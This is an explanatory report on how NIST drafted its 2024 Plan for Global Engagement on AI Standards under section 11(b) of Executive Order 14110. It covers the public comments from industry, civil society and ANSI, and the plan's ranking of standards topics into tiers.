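# Section 11 of Executive Order 14110 and the writing of NIST's 2024 plan for global engagement on AI standards

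## What the order required and who had to deliver it

President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. In section 11(b), he instructed his Secretary of Commerce to draw up a plan for working with other countries on technical standards for AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards, wrote the plan and published it on 26 July 2024 as *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (NIST AI 100-5).

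The passage takes up about half a page of a text nearly forty pages long. It is hard to understand without some idea of what a standard is and how little control the American government has over how standards are written.

### Standards and who writes them

Section 11(b) concerns standards that are documents, not physical objects such as laboratory reference materials. NIST took its definition of a standard from a guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish standards for use worldwide. Under that definition, a standard sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, and the participants must have reached consensus on it and a recognised body must have approved it. A company's in-house safety policy does not qualify, even if many people follow it. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), on AI concepts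 and terminology, and ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), on management systems for AI, do qualify. Both came from SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, and both are "horizontal", meaning that they apply across industries. A standard for AI in healthcare alone would be "vertical".

Standards development organisations (SDOs) convene the experts and publish the resulting standards. The United States has hundreds of them, mostly private, and most do no work on AI. Federal officials take part alongside people from industry, universities and elsewhere. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), also private, coordinates the system and updates a national strategy for it every five years. NIST contrasts this private-sector-led approach with practice in the European Union and China, where governments steer more. It describes top-down systems in which the state may fund national delegations, host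 meetings and direct people to develop particular standards.

The Secretary of Commerce cannot create a consensus standard by order. She can send experts to meetings, pay for research and try to persuade other governments. Agencies can also cite a finished standard in a regulation or a purchasing contract. Biden's order calls for a plan for global "engagement", which fairly describes all of these activities.

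Timing is also difficult. A committee that starts before the science is ready may produce an ill-founded standard, which firms will ignore, or suffer under if a regulator makes it compulsory. If the committee starts late, the technology may have changed, or the dominant firms may have already built around their own methods. NIST concedes that AI moves fast enough for the existing process to struggle. Guidelines and technical reports are quicker to write, but they have less consensus behind them.

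Governments care about standards partly because of trade. If two countries set different requirements for the same product, the difference is a barrier to trade, and a common standard removes it. This effect on trade also makes standards attractive to governments that want to give their own firms an advantage. NIST warned in 2019 that some governments used standards to support domestic industrial policy, sometimes to the detriment of open competition.

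Regulation is the other reason, and perhaps the more important one for AI. Unlike mobile phones, which need shared protocols to connect, AI systems mostly work without them, so AI standards have tended to arrive after the technology and to deal with vocabulary, governance and measurement, which regulators need. Intergovernmental groups such as the OECD and the G7 have agreed on broad principles for AI, and standards turn such principles into instructions that a project manager can follow. If two jurisdictions base their rules on the same definitions and metrics, a company can move between them more easily even if the laws differ. The people on standards committees therefore seem to decide much of what "trustworthy" AI means in practice.

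This is NIST's own argument for the importance of its field, and NIST acknowledges a weakness in it. Most standards development organisations do not track what happens to a standard after publication. They may know how many copies they sold, but sales are a poor guide to how many organisations changed their practices.

### The 2019 plan

NIST had done a similar job once before. In February 2019 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859, on American leadership in AI, which required a plan for federal engagement in AI standards. NIST responded with *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019) on 9 August of that year. Its catalogue credits the plan to Tabassi, Carnahan and colleagues (2019). Elham Tabassi also co-wrote the 2024 plan.

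The 2019 plan was mainly advice to federal agencies. It called for AI standards in nine areas: terminology, risk management, safety, trustworthiness, metrics, networking, data and knowledge handling, how people interact with AI, and methods for testing performance and reporting the results.

The 2019 plan also described four levels of agency involvement in a standards committee, which were monitoring, participating, influencing and leading. The first three of its four recommendations covered coordination among agencies, research on how to write trustworthiness into standards, and partnerships with the private sector. The fourth, on dealing with other countries, was the shortest. The government was to promote American priorities abroad, exchange information with "like-minded countries" and keep track of what foreign governments were doing. Section 11(b) in effect required a separate plan on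 this fourth subject.

By then, NIST was already the federal coordinator for AI standards, a role the 2019 plan had called for. Tabassi was the first person to hold it, according to Brookings (2025), the think tank she later joined. NIST also chaired an interagency committee on standards policy, which had a working group for AI. In March 2022, NIST reported to Congress on how far agencies had carried out the 2019 recommendations.

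### Section 11(b), clause by clause

Section 11(b) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) put the Secretary of Commerce in charge, "in coordination with the Secretary of State" and with the heads of other relevant agencies "as appropriate". Commerce therefore had to coordinate with State but could choose which other agencies to involve. The task covered standards for AI "outside of military and intelligence areas".

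Section 11(b) gave the Secretary a general duty to "lead preparations for a coordinated effort" with key allies and partners and with SDOs. The effort was meant to drive the development and use of consensus standards, along with cooperation and information sharing. This is a modest duty, and it would be hard to show that anyone had failed in it. Section 11(b) does not mention competitors, so its choice of partners is narrower than in the order's statement of policy, where Biden undertook to promote AI safety principles with "other nations, including our competitors".

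Section 11(b) does not name NIST as the responsible agency either. Sections 4.1 and 11(c) require the Secretary of Commerce to act "through" NIST's director, but section 11(b) omits that wording and mentions NIST only as the publisher of a framework. Nobody seems to have treated the omission as significant. NIST (2023) listed section 11 among its own assignments when it asked the public for information in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, on 21 December 2023.

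Three specific duties follow, each under the word "shall".

**The plan.** Within 270 days the Secretary had to "establish a plan for global engagement on promoting and developing AI standards". The plan's lines of effort "may include" four topics:

- AI nomenclature and terminology
- best practices for capturing, processing, protecting and analysing data
- the trustworthiness, verification and assurance of AI systems
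- AI risk management

The order required a plan but only suggested its topics, so a plan that covered two of them, or four different ones, would have complied. Each suggested topic has a close counterpart among the nine areas of 2019.

Section 11(b) also does not require NIST to publish the plan or consult anyone outside government about it. The order's general principles require agencies to consider the views of industry, academia and civil society only "as feasible". NIST did more than the text strictly required when it called for comments and published a draft.

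Within 180 days of establishing the plan, the Secretary had to report to the President on "priority actions taken pursuant to the plan". This is probably the most demanding clause, because it presupposes that agencies would have acted by then. However, the report was for the President alone, and the clause does not provide for making it public.

The Secretary had to ensure that the principles of two existing documents guided "such efforts". The phrase most naturally refers to the whole coordinated effort, not just the written plan.

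The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), released in January 2023, is NIST's voluntary guide for organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI systems. Congress had called for such a framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology, released in May 2023, covers AI among other technologies and renewed the government's support for international standards work led by the private sector.

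The duty was mandatory but loose, since principles can guide a plan in many directions. Still, a plan in which the federal government told SDOs what to write would have been hard to reconcile with the strategy. The reference to the AI RMF also suited NIST's existing work. The agency was already trying to get the framework's content into international standards, and it had published "crosswalks", documents that match the framework's parts to those of other standards and frameworks.

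The order provided no money for this work. Agencies had to carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", under the order's general provisions.

### The deadlines

NIST published the plan on 26 July 2024, the 270th day after 30 October 2023. The 180th day after publication was 22 January 2025, though a slide deck of 11 June 2024, *AI Innovation Lab* (Tabassi, 2024), appears to put the report at 26 January, six calendar months after the plan. A report delivered on either date would have gone to the next president, because Biden's term ended on 20 January 2025. According to NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, the order ceased to have effect that day.

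NIST also had other work due that summer. Section 4.1 set the same 270-day deadline for companion guides on generative AI and secure software development, and for guidelines on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws.

### The State Department's share

Section 11 concerns American leadership abroad and gives the Secretary of State the broader role. Section 11(a) required the Secretary to lead diplomacy on AI outside military and intelligence matters, seek a "strong international framework" for AI's risks and benefits, and coordinate the activities under the later subsections, including Commerce's standards work. Section 11(c) gave State and the US Agency for International Development a year to develop a global research agenda and to publish, with NIST's help, a playbook on AI in global development based on the AI RMF.

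### The officials and the authors

Gina Raimondo was Secretary of Commerce. Laurie Locascio was director of NIST and Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology. Both made statements in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities* on the day Biden signed the order. Raimondo spoke of seizing AI's potential while mitigating its dangers, and Locascio spoke of evaluation guidelines and testing environments. Neither mentioned a plan for global engagement on standards, which suggests that publicizing it was a low priority for them.

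Their names appear on the plan's title page. The people who wrote the plan are listed instead in NIST's publications catalogue, which credits Dunietz, Tabassi and two colleagues, Mark Latonero and Kamie Roberts (2024).

Jesse Dunietz, the plan's first author, is a computer scientist with a background in natural language processing. NIST's *Unleashing AI Innovation, Enabling Trust Symposium Speaker Biographies* (September 2024) lists him as in charge of standards, international contacts and technical help on AI policy at the NIST AI Innovation Lab, which the plan gives as its contact address. He had come from a fellowship at the State Department, where he led its international work on AI and human rights. He therefore knew both of the departments that section 11(b) required to cooperate, and he was the plan's main drafter if the order of names is a guide.

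Elham Tabassi had the longest history with the subject. She joined NIST in 1999 as a bench scientist, according to Brookings' *Elham Tabassi*, and had been a member of SC 42. In September 2023, shortly before the order, she was associate director for emerging technologies in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory (NIST, 2023). She had led the development of the AI RMF, one of the two documents that had to guide the plan.

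NIST (2024) announced on 7 February 2024 that Raimondo had made her chief technology officer of the US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST that supported the Commerce Department's duties under the order. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, she would lead the institute's key technical programmes, including research, guidance and evaluations of AI models. She was also NIST's chief AI advisor, and she presented the deadlines in June under that title, for the AI Innovation Lab.

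Mark Latonero worked on both the order and the plan. He had been deputy director of the National AI Initiative Office at the White House, where he helped lead international AI policy, including work on the order. Before that he was a senior policy advisor at NIST and worked on the AI RMF. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo later appointed him head of international engagement at the U.S. AI Safety Institute, to seek "globally aligned approaches to guidance, testing, and standards development" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). NIST reported the appointment on 16 April 2024, thirteen days before it released the draft plan, so most of the drafting time had passed before he took up that post.

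Kamie Roberts handled relations with outside organisations. NIST's staff page *Kamie Roberts* (2019, last updated September 2025) lists her as associate director of the Office of Government and Industrial Liaison in the Information Technology Laboratory. She also managed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 290 organisations working on guidelines and standards for AI measurement. NIST consulted the consortium about the draft. Earlier, she spent six years on loan to the White House science office, coordinating federal research on networking and information technology.

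## The April 2024 draft and the public comments

NIST produced a draft plan six months after the order. It first sought public comment through a request for information of 21 December 2023, which also covered other assignments under the order. Comments were due by 2 February 2024, and by NIST's count, more than 65 of them dealt with AI standards.

NIST also held listening sessions with people from businesses, universities, civil society, federal agencies and foreign governments. Foreign officials could therefore comment on the American plan for working with them before NIST released a draft.

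During its consultations, NIST heard that most participants in AI standards committees came from industry, and that large technology companies were the best informed and most active. Startups that knew about the work could not always afford to join. Some commenters thought that academics and civil society groups stayed away because they were unsure what standards could do for them or found the procedures for taking part unclear. Many commenters worried that low- and middle-income countries were largely absent.

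NIST combined this with contributions from the State Department, the US Agency for International Development, other parts of the Commerce Department and other agencies. NIST did not say which agency supplied which part of the text.

### The release of 29 April

NIST published the draft on 29 April 2024, almost three months before the plan was due. The Department of Commerce announced it together with three other NIST drafts:

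- NIST AI 600-1, a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, with 13 risks and more than 400 actions for managing them
- NIST SP 800-218A, on secure software development for generative AI, including protection against malicious training data
- NIST AI 100-4, on ways to detect, authenticate and label content that AI has created or altered

The standards plan came last of the four in the announcement and got two short paragraphs. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the whole package showed "our commitment to transparency and feedback from all stakeholders". NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, discussed the generative AI guidance. She said that generative AI carried risks "significantly different from those we see with traditional software" and that the guidance documents would help software creators to reduce them. As in October 2023, neither official singled out the standards plan.

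Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, showed more interest in the draft. She spoke to the journalist Gabby Miller for a Tech Policy Press article that summarised all four documents (Miller (2024), in *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order*). NIST had sorted possible topics for standards into three tiers by how urgent they were and how ready the science was. Toner thought this was the useful part because it at least listed specific areas. People had been calling for American leadership on AI standards for years, she said, without making clear "what are we actually standardizing?" She also thought NIST had done well for an agency so short of money and staff.

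The announcement does not mention Elham Tabassi, the plan's second author. On 11 June, nine days after comments closed, she briefed NIST's outside advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. NIST's agenda gave her and Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the AI Safety Institute, a total of twenty minutes to cover the agency's AI work, followed by a discussion. Tabassi's slides list the draft plan among the April releases. They also describe NIST's job as the government's AI standards coordinator as working with other agencies and industry to identify critical standards activities, strategies and gaps. The slides do not give her opinion of the draft or the comments.

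### How the comment period worked

On 7 May, NIST (2024) formally asked for comments on all four drafts in a Federal Register notice. The deadline was 11:59 p.m. on Sunday 2 June, 26 days after the notice and 34 after the drafts were released. People could comment by email, by post or through the government's regulations website, under docket NIST-2024-0001. NIST refused confidential submissions and promised to post every relevant comment that arrived on time.

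NIST later counted 57 comments on the plan, but its web list of submitters names only 36. The list omits ANSI, which submitted a letter on 31 May. Of the 36 listed comments, 25 arrived on the day of the deadline. One arrived on 18 June, although the notice had warned that NIST might not consider late submissions.

More than half of the named submitters are companies or trade associations. The others include a few individuals, two privacy groups and the attorney general of Tennessee, who wrote with 13 other states. The comments thus had much the same imbalance that people had told NIST existed in standards committees.

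NIST had less than eight weeks between the comment deadline and publication to revise the text, and in that time it also had to consider the views of the AI Safety Institute Consortium.

### What industry wanted

The larger business groups liked the draft and mainly wanted NIST to keep to it. Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives, argued that industry should keep leading the development of standards because it builds and deploys the systems and knows what is practical. It favoured voluntary standards, which firms can adapt as the technology changes, with stricter ones for the highest-risk uses of AI. It also agreed with NIST that standards bodies should not set standards before the science supports them.

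Business Roundtable mainly asked for more emphasis on the American model of collaboration with industry. According to the association, NIST said in the April draft that both friends and adversaries of the United States used "top-down" approaches to standards, and that these were slow. In the July final version, NIST still contrasted the American system with top-down ones but did not call the latter slow. It wrote instead that developing any standard through the formal process tends to take a long time. If Business Roundtable described the draft correctly, NIST softened a comparison that the association had hoped to see strengthened.

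TechNet (2024), a network of technology executives, wanted standards to rest on scientific evidence "and not policy preferences". NIST had said that AI standards should reflect social considerations, among other things, and TechNet feared that these would distract from consistent and unbiased evaluation methods. It argued that individual nations could consider their own cultural risks, but that agreements among many nations should stick to scientific practice.

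TechNet's worry has some basis, since a committee whose members disagree about values may take a long time to reach the metrics. But values and metrics are hard to separate in practice. A test for bias, for example, has to start from a decision about which groups and which harms to measure, and that decision is not purely scientific. Business Roundtable did not share TechNet's worry and said it was "particularly encouraged" by NIST's commitment to standards that were sensitive to societal considerations.

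In July, NIST still wanted standards to respond to societal considerations, and it argued that many AI standards have to deal directly with how people and AI systems affect each other. It acknowledged that views would differ between countries and suggested looking for common ground in existing international agreements, including those on human rights.

TechNet may have had more success with a smaller point. It quoted the April draft as saying that a standard would be more useful "the more grounded" it was "in the underpinning science", and added that decades of real-world experience showed that standards also had to consider market needs. The July version of that sentence refers to the underpinning science "and in stakeholders' real-world experiences". This is weak evidence of TechNet's influence, because TechNet could have shortened its quotation and left out similar words that were already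 in the April draft.

NIST also made the text slightly more cautious about regulation. In the April draft, as quoted by Miller, it wrote that governments "will" require some AI standards by regulation. In July it changed "will" to "may". This change fits the business groups' preference for voluntary standards, though neither Business Roundtable nor TechNet asked for it.

TechNet also asked the government to involve companies when it discussed standards in government-only meetings. Without their involvement, it said, officials might agree to things that American firms could not support. The July version recommends that the State Department and the International Trade Administration, part of the Commerce Department, build private-sector participation or exchanges into existing talks between governments.

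The clearest match between a comment and a change concerns incident response, meaning an organisation's plans for dealing with an AI system that fails or causes harm. According to its own summary, the Professional Services Council, which represents companies that sell services to the federal government, mainly wanted American leadership on global AI standards, a role for trade associations, attention to standards for particular sectors, and priority for incident response and recovery plans (PSC, 2024). A law firm's list of the April topics, JD Supra's *The NIST Hops on the AI Bandwagon*, puts those plans in the second tier, among topics that needed more scientific work. In July, NIST moved them to the first tier, as urgent and ready for standardisation. It pointed to the OECD's work on defining AI incidents as a basis, but conceded that how to handle different kinds of incident might need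 more study.

Compared with JD Supra's list, the July version also adds privacy to the security topic and has new entries for training-data practices and for measuring the performance of AI hardware. It moves channels for reporting problems to developers from their own second-tier entry into a first-tier topic on transparency, where NIST said they still required research. These changes may have come from the comments, the consortium or within government.

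### Smaller firms and the cost of taking part

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which has nearly 400 member companies, supported NIST's choice of urgent topics but was more concerned about whether American firms could afford to take part in standards work (SIIA, 2024). It suggested grants to help small and medium-sized businesses attend international standards meetings, and acknowledged that NIST might need new money or legal authority from Congress to offer them.

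NIST did not propose such grants. The July version recommends training, handbooks, workshops and regular meetings for smaller American organisations. It also suggests using foreign assistance funds to train and support people from partner countries who want to join standards bodies, so on this point it offers more direct help to participants abroad than to small American firms. This may reflect which budgets already existed.

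Credo AI, an AI governance company, had a longer list of requests, arranged by the stages of a standard's life (Gamboa, 2024, *Credo AI's Comments on NIST’s Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*). It wanted governments to explore mutual recognition agreements before anyone writes a standard, as a way for companies to comply with rules in several countries. During the writing, the committee should make sure that organisations of all sizes could act on the standard. Afterwards, organisations should be able to share how they used it, voluntarily and anonymously, so that others could judge whether it worked.

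The last proposal addressed the fact that most SDOs do not track the adoption of their standards. In July, NIST recommended exploring ways for potential users of a standard to help track its adoption and share their experiences, but it did not take up anonymity or mention mutual recognition agreements.

Credo AI also wanted a standard for auditing how organisations manage AI risk, and clearer definitions of "algorithmic discrimination", "risk assessment" and "AI impact assessment". NIST left conformity assessment in the second tier, reasoning that assessors first need a settled standard. It noted one exception, ISO/IEC 42001, for which work on conformity assessment had already begun. NIST's own examples of terms that needed defining were different and mostly technical, such as fine-tuning, red-teaming and the openness of models.

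Gamboa reported that some government agencies were struggling to understand when and how to use NIST's AI RMF, and Credo AI asked NIST to give them more help. This is awkward because the plan's guiding principles come partly from the same framework.

### Civil society, research and AI safety groups

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group in Washington, commented on three of the four drafts. On the standards plan, EPIC (2024) argued that NIST must meaningfully involve civil society, academia and the communities that AI affects throughout the development of global standards. It cited the work of groups outside the United States, such as Data Privacy Brazil, as evidence of what they could contribute.

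EPIC and the business groups agreed that many kinds of people should take part, which Business Roundtable said explicitly, but they differed in emphasis. Business Roundtable wanted industry to lead, with support from civil society, government and academia, while EPIC asked that people who do not build the systems have influence at every stage.

NIST's final position is closer to Business Roundtable's. The agency kept the private sector in the lead and described a broad mix of participants as a way to make standards meet the needs of the people who use them or are affected by them. It also took on the task of consulting civil society as well as companies about which standards projects to prioritise. EPIC could fairly count that as progress, although NIST still makes the final choice.

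The other submitters on NIST's list include Microsoft, OpenAI, two policy research organisations (the RAND Corporation and the Federation of American Scientists), and two groups concerned with the dangers of advanced AI (the London company Conjecture and the campaign group Control AI). All six comments arrived on 2 June. The list gives names and dates but no positions, and these organisations' general views on AI don't reliably show what they wanted from a plan on standards.

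### ANSI's letter, request by request

On 31 May, ANSI sent a response on behalf of the standards community, compiled from its members' submissions. ANSI (2024) commended NIST for recognising that open, transparent and consensus-driven processes produce the best standards. It urged the government to keep prioritising standards that apply across sectors, pointed to the work of SC 42, and supported more help for low- and middle-income countries. NIST was already inclined to do all of this. The more specific requests are easier to compare with the final text.

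One request was for a definition of standards-related activity. The July version gives one in footnote 9, taken from the Commerce Department. It covers developing, revising, interpreting, implementing and applying a standard. The breadth matters because NIST wanted the plan to include work before and after a committee writes a standard, such as early research and tools for users.

ANSI also wanted the plan to refer to the United States Standards Strategy, its own account of how the American standards system should work. In Appendix A.2 of the July version, NIST describes the strategy as setting out what private-sector-led standards contribute to competition and innovation.

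ANSI is the American member of ISO, one of SC 42's two parent bodies, and it asked for a softer judgement of the subcommittee's technical reports, which are surveys and discussions that come before a standard. In July, NIST criticized the reports mildly, writing that they "represent a consensus of conceptual thought" and inform later work, "though not all have led directly to operationalizable standards". NIST also kept figures showing that only 3 of SC 42's 28 published projects and 4 of the 33 in progress concerned measurement, and that none dealt with the effects on society of AI systems already in use. This is probably the more serious criticism, because the plan treats testing as an urgent need.

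ANSI had also given examples of accredited SDOs that were working on or considering AI standards for particular sectors. Appendix B of the July version lists SDOs doing the same, in fields from robotics to prescription drugs, and NIST says it drew its survey of standards bodies from public comments.

These matches do not show that ANSI alone caused the changes, because its members could also write to NIST separately, and the earlier request for information had already produced dozens of comments on standards.

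ANSI also asked for a mechanism for updating the plan's priorities as the technology changed, but NIST did not create one. NIST agreed in July that the urgency and readiness of topics "may need to be reassessed" and wrote that the standards community should think harder about how to judge readiness. However, it set no date for a review, put nobody in charge of one and described no procedure for moving a topic from one tier to another. ANSI's request seems reasonable, since the priorities had already shifted between April and July.

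## What the final plan of July 2024 says

NIST's editorial review board approved the plan on 25 July 2024, and the agency released it the next day, the order's deadline. In early May, Elham Tabassi had told Tammy Haddad in a conversation hosted by Audioboom that NIST was on track to deliver all four of its April drafts by the end of July. NIST published final versions of three of them. It sent the White House a report on synthetic content, the subject of the fourth, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

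The Commerce Department's press release, *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, covered five NIST products, listing the standards plan last. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called AI "the defining technology of our generation" and said the releases showed a commitment to giving developers, deployers and users the tools to harness AI safely. Her closest reference to the plan's subject was a promise to "safeguard America's role as the global leader in AI".

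NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, repeated her April statement about the unusual risks of generative AI almost word for word. She changed "transformative" to "transformational" and added a mention of a new testing platform. Neither official mentioned the standards plan.

The administration also released a roadmap for carrying out the National Standards Strategy on 26 July, and the White House announced it in *Implementing the National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2024). Three days later, NIST quoted Locascio as saying of the roadmap, "This plan is a call to action". A reader could easily mistake this for a comment on the AI plan.

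### The four outcomes

The main text of the plan is nineteen pages long, followed by appendices on how standards work and who was writing them. NIST began with four outcomes that it wanted from engagement:

- scientifically sound AI standards that people can obtain and will want to adopt
- standards that reflect the needs and contributions of diverse groups around the world
- a process that is open, transparent and driven by consensus
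- stronger international relationships as a result of the work

To meet diverse needs, NIST favoured "performance-based" standards, which set a result and leave the method to the user. For example, a standard for a hiring tool might limit the difference in error rates between groups of applicants without telling the developer how to achieve it. A small firm and a large one could then comply in different ways. But these standards need agreed metrics, which NIST acknowledged that AI often lacked. Until those metrics exist, organisations have to rely on process standards, such as those for managing risk.

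NIST also wanted participants to apply their existing commitments in standards committees. For instance, many companies have endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, and NIST suggested that they reflect those principles when they negotiate the text of a standard.

The outcome on relationships is the hardest to check. NIST argued that experts who know each other share information outside formal meetings and find common positions more easily. This seems right, but relationships could improve without anyone finishing a standard.

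### Too early and too late

NIST insists on sound science because of the risk in writing standards too early. It warned that a standard written before the science is ready may be "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent".

Business Roundtable valued this caution as a way to preserve the capacity for innovation. But someone could also use the same caution to delay a standard indefinitely, since there is always more science to do. NIST partly addressed this problem by acknowledging that late standards fail too. It recommended that people who want a standard quickly consider the full range of SDOs and document types, and use any available procedures for speeding up the process.

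In the meantime, NIST expected crosswalks between frameworks to remain useful. It considered international standards more durable and more widely acceptable than crosswalks, but much slower to produce. It gave this slowness as one reason that countries and regions had taken different approaches to AI.

NIST did not say how much science is enough to start work on a standard, so two people could accept its argument about timing and still disagree about whether to start on a particular one.

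### How NIST ranked the topics

NIST sorted topics into three tiers using four criteria:

- **Need:** experts and other interested groups have identified a well-defined and widely recognised need for an international standard.
- **Global involvement:** participation from around the world would substantially improve the standard's speed, quality, relevance or adoption.
- **Timeliness:** prompt delivery would make the standard much more useful, for example because other standards depend on it.
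- **Foundations:** the scientific work for a robust standard exists, or researchers could strengthen it.

NIST applied these criteria qualitatively, without scores or weights, so outsiders cannot reconstruct why it put a topic in one tier rather than another. The last criterion seems to have mattered most, because NIST described the topics in all three tiers as needed.

Work was under way on how to judge readiness more rigorously. The programme for ANSI's *AI & Machine Learning Brainstorming Session* (2024), held nine days before the plan came out, lists a briefing by Clare Allocca of NIST on "Standards Readiness Considerations".

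The plan puts eight topics in its top tier, as urgently needed and ready for standardisation. To include a topic, NIST required only that at least one part of it have a strong scientific basis, so other parts may not be ready.

| Topic | What a standard could build on | What needed more work |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology and taxonomy | ISO/IEC 22989; work by the OECD and a US-EU council | Newer terms, such as those for generative AI |
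| Measurement methods and metrics | General testing methods; research on bias | Red-teaming; effects on people in realistic settings |
| Origins of digital content | Metadata that records where content came from | Watermarking; detection of synthetic content |
| Risk-based management | The AI RMF; ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 | How organisations set and apply their tolerance for risk |
| Security and privacy | Ordinary cybersecurity; NIST's work on attacks against AI | Defences against threats specific to AI |
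| Transparency among AI actors | Model cards, data cards and lists of software components | Ways for users to report problems to developers |
| Training data practices | SC 42's existing work on data | Adaptation to newer kinds of dataset |
| Incident response and recovery | OECD work on incidents; practice in cybersecurity | Responses to different kinds of incident |

The second tier has three topics that needed more scientific work or maturity. One is the resource consumption of AI models, including energy use. Researchers had explored ways to measure it but had no standard approach. The other two are conformity assessment and datasets for testing, which both depend on earlier agreement. For example, people must agree on what to test and how before they can settle on a standard test dataset.

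The third tier also has three topics, all of which needed significant foundational work:

- **Interpretability and explainability.** Researchers had proposed many techniques for explaining an AI system's output, but had little evidence of which ones were useful for which purposes. NIST suggested considering whether testing and transparency might bring similar benefits.
- **Human-AI configuration.** This concerns how to arrange people and AI systems so that they make good decisions together.
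- **Hardware performance and resource use.** Specialised chips differ in design, and some trade precision for speed, which makes them hard to compare.

NIST's executive summary omits the hardware topic, perhaps because the agency had added it after April.

### Testing and measurement

NIST thought that shared practices for the testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) of AI systems would allow more rigorous discussion of what a system can do and what its risks are. These practices would also supply the metrics for performance-based standards, and a committee could then define what counts as an effective way to reduce a risk.

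NIST considered two parts of the topic ready. The first was general methods, such as demonstrating construct validity, which means that a test measures what its designers intend. For example, a model's high score on an exam is poor evidence of reasoning if the model had already seen the answers. The second was testing for bias, on which NIST had already published a substantial study.

Other parts needed faster research first, including procedures for red-teaming, ways to measure how people fare when they use a system in realistic settings, and ways to tell whether a safeguard works and keeps working. NIST also did not yet know which approaches worked best for some types of risk, including risks to safety.

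Even the ready parts had somewhat thin support. Besides the bias study, NIST cited one of its own documents that it had not yet published and an ISO/IEC project still in development. *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a set of NIST slides from March, keeps TEVV in the top tier, although the agency was still drafting its own text on the subject.

Outside researchers soon cited this part of the plan. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) treats NIST's list as a useful illustration of the standards needed to make the most advanced AI safe, and *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) quotes the TEVV passage at length. The list seems to be a good guide to which standards are needed, but a weaker guide to which are ready for standardization, because NIST wanted to study some parts further, including red-teaming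 and tests for safety risks, which matter a great deal for advanced systems.

SC 42's record supports NIST's concern about measurement. By NIST's count in June 2024, only about one in nine of the subcommittee's published and current projects focused on measurement, covering topics such as classification accuracy, the robustness of neural networks and data quality. By comparison, six of the 28 published projects were about big data. Eleven of the 28 were technical reports.

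SC 42 had also started work on several topics that NIST considered unready. Its current projects included a technical specification on explainability and reports on environmental sustainability and human-machine teaming. A report can reasonably come before the science has matured, but the specification is harder to reconcile with NIST's ranking. The tiers are advice to participants in standards work, and committees are free to disregard them.

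The subcommittee has since published more. ISO's project list shows the sustainability report as published, and the retailer iTeh Standards lists 46 published standards on its page *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*. That total does not show how many concern measurement.

### Comparison with the order's suggestions

Biden's order suggested four areas for the plan to cover. The plan covers all of them, mostly in its top tier of topics. Terminology and risk management each have their own topic. The plan divides data practices among training data, security and privacy, and test datasets. Verification and assurance correspond to three topics, which are testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), transparency among AI actors, and conformity assessment.

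NIST added the origins of digital content, energy use and the performance of AI hardware, which have no clear counterpart in the order's list. It also added incident response, which could fall under risk management, and interpretability, which could fall under trustworthiness. Human-AI configuration is another addition that could fall under an item already on the list.

The additions in the lower tiers committed NIST to little, because it mainly wanted more research on them. Incident response and the origins of digital content are more significant additions, because NIST proposed both for immediate standards work.

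### The American system and the others

NIST contrasted the American system with those of the European Union and China, and wrote that governments with a larger role in standards have more leverage to use them for competition, innovation policy and geopolitical influence.

NIST gave much more evidence about Europe than about China. Its survey of standards bodies has an entry for CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, but none for a Chinese body. In 2020 the two organisations set up a joint committee on AI, which later accepted a request from the European Commission for standards to support the EU AI Act. The resulting "harmonised" standards are voluntary, but a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. NIST also noted that Americans and other outsiders sometimes had limited access to the process.

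The European request is a good test of NIST's argument about timing. The Commission wanted standards on accuracy, robustness, human oversight and several other subjects by April 2025. As of June 2024, the joint committee had adopted some ISO/IEC standards but published none of its own. The committee could not easily wait for the science, because companies needed to know how to comply with the law. NIST reported the deadline but did not discuss this conflict.

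The contrast with the American system is also a matter of degree. NIST associated state-funded delegations and meetings with top-down systems, yet it recommended that the US government pay to train foreign participants and hold regular meetings of its own. The systems still differ, because NIST did not propose that the government tell anyone to develop a particular standard.

### Recommended activities and the agencies named

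NIST addressed most of its recommendations to everyone in the United States with an interest in AI standards, including companies, universities and civil society groups. It expected many of the recommendations to depend on private-sector leadership. The recommendations fall into three groups.

NIST recommended more research on the priority topics and wider sharing of tools that help people implement standards. It also wanted committees that write vertical standards, which cover a single sector, to build on horizontal standards, which apply across sectors, so that hospitals and banks, for example, do not define the same term in unrelated ways.

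To increase participation, NIST suggested that US organisations budget for standards work and reward staff who do it. Abroad, it wanted translations of important documents and a scientific network of standards experts, with strong representation from low- and middle-income countries. It also proposed a "roadshow" at AI conferences, where many researchers know the technology well but know little about standards.

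To promote alignment between countries, NIST wanted people to prefer international standards to national or regional ones and to arrange exchanges between experts from different countries. It also called for more study of open-source software, whose developers sometimes reach a consensus outside any standards body.

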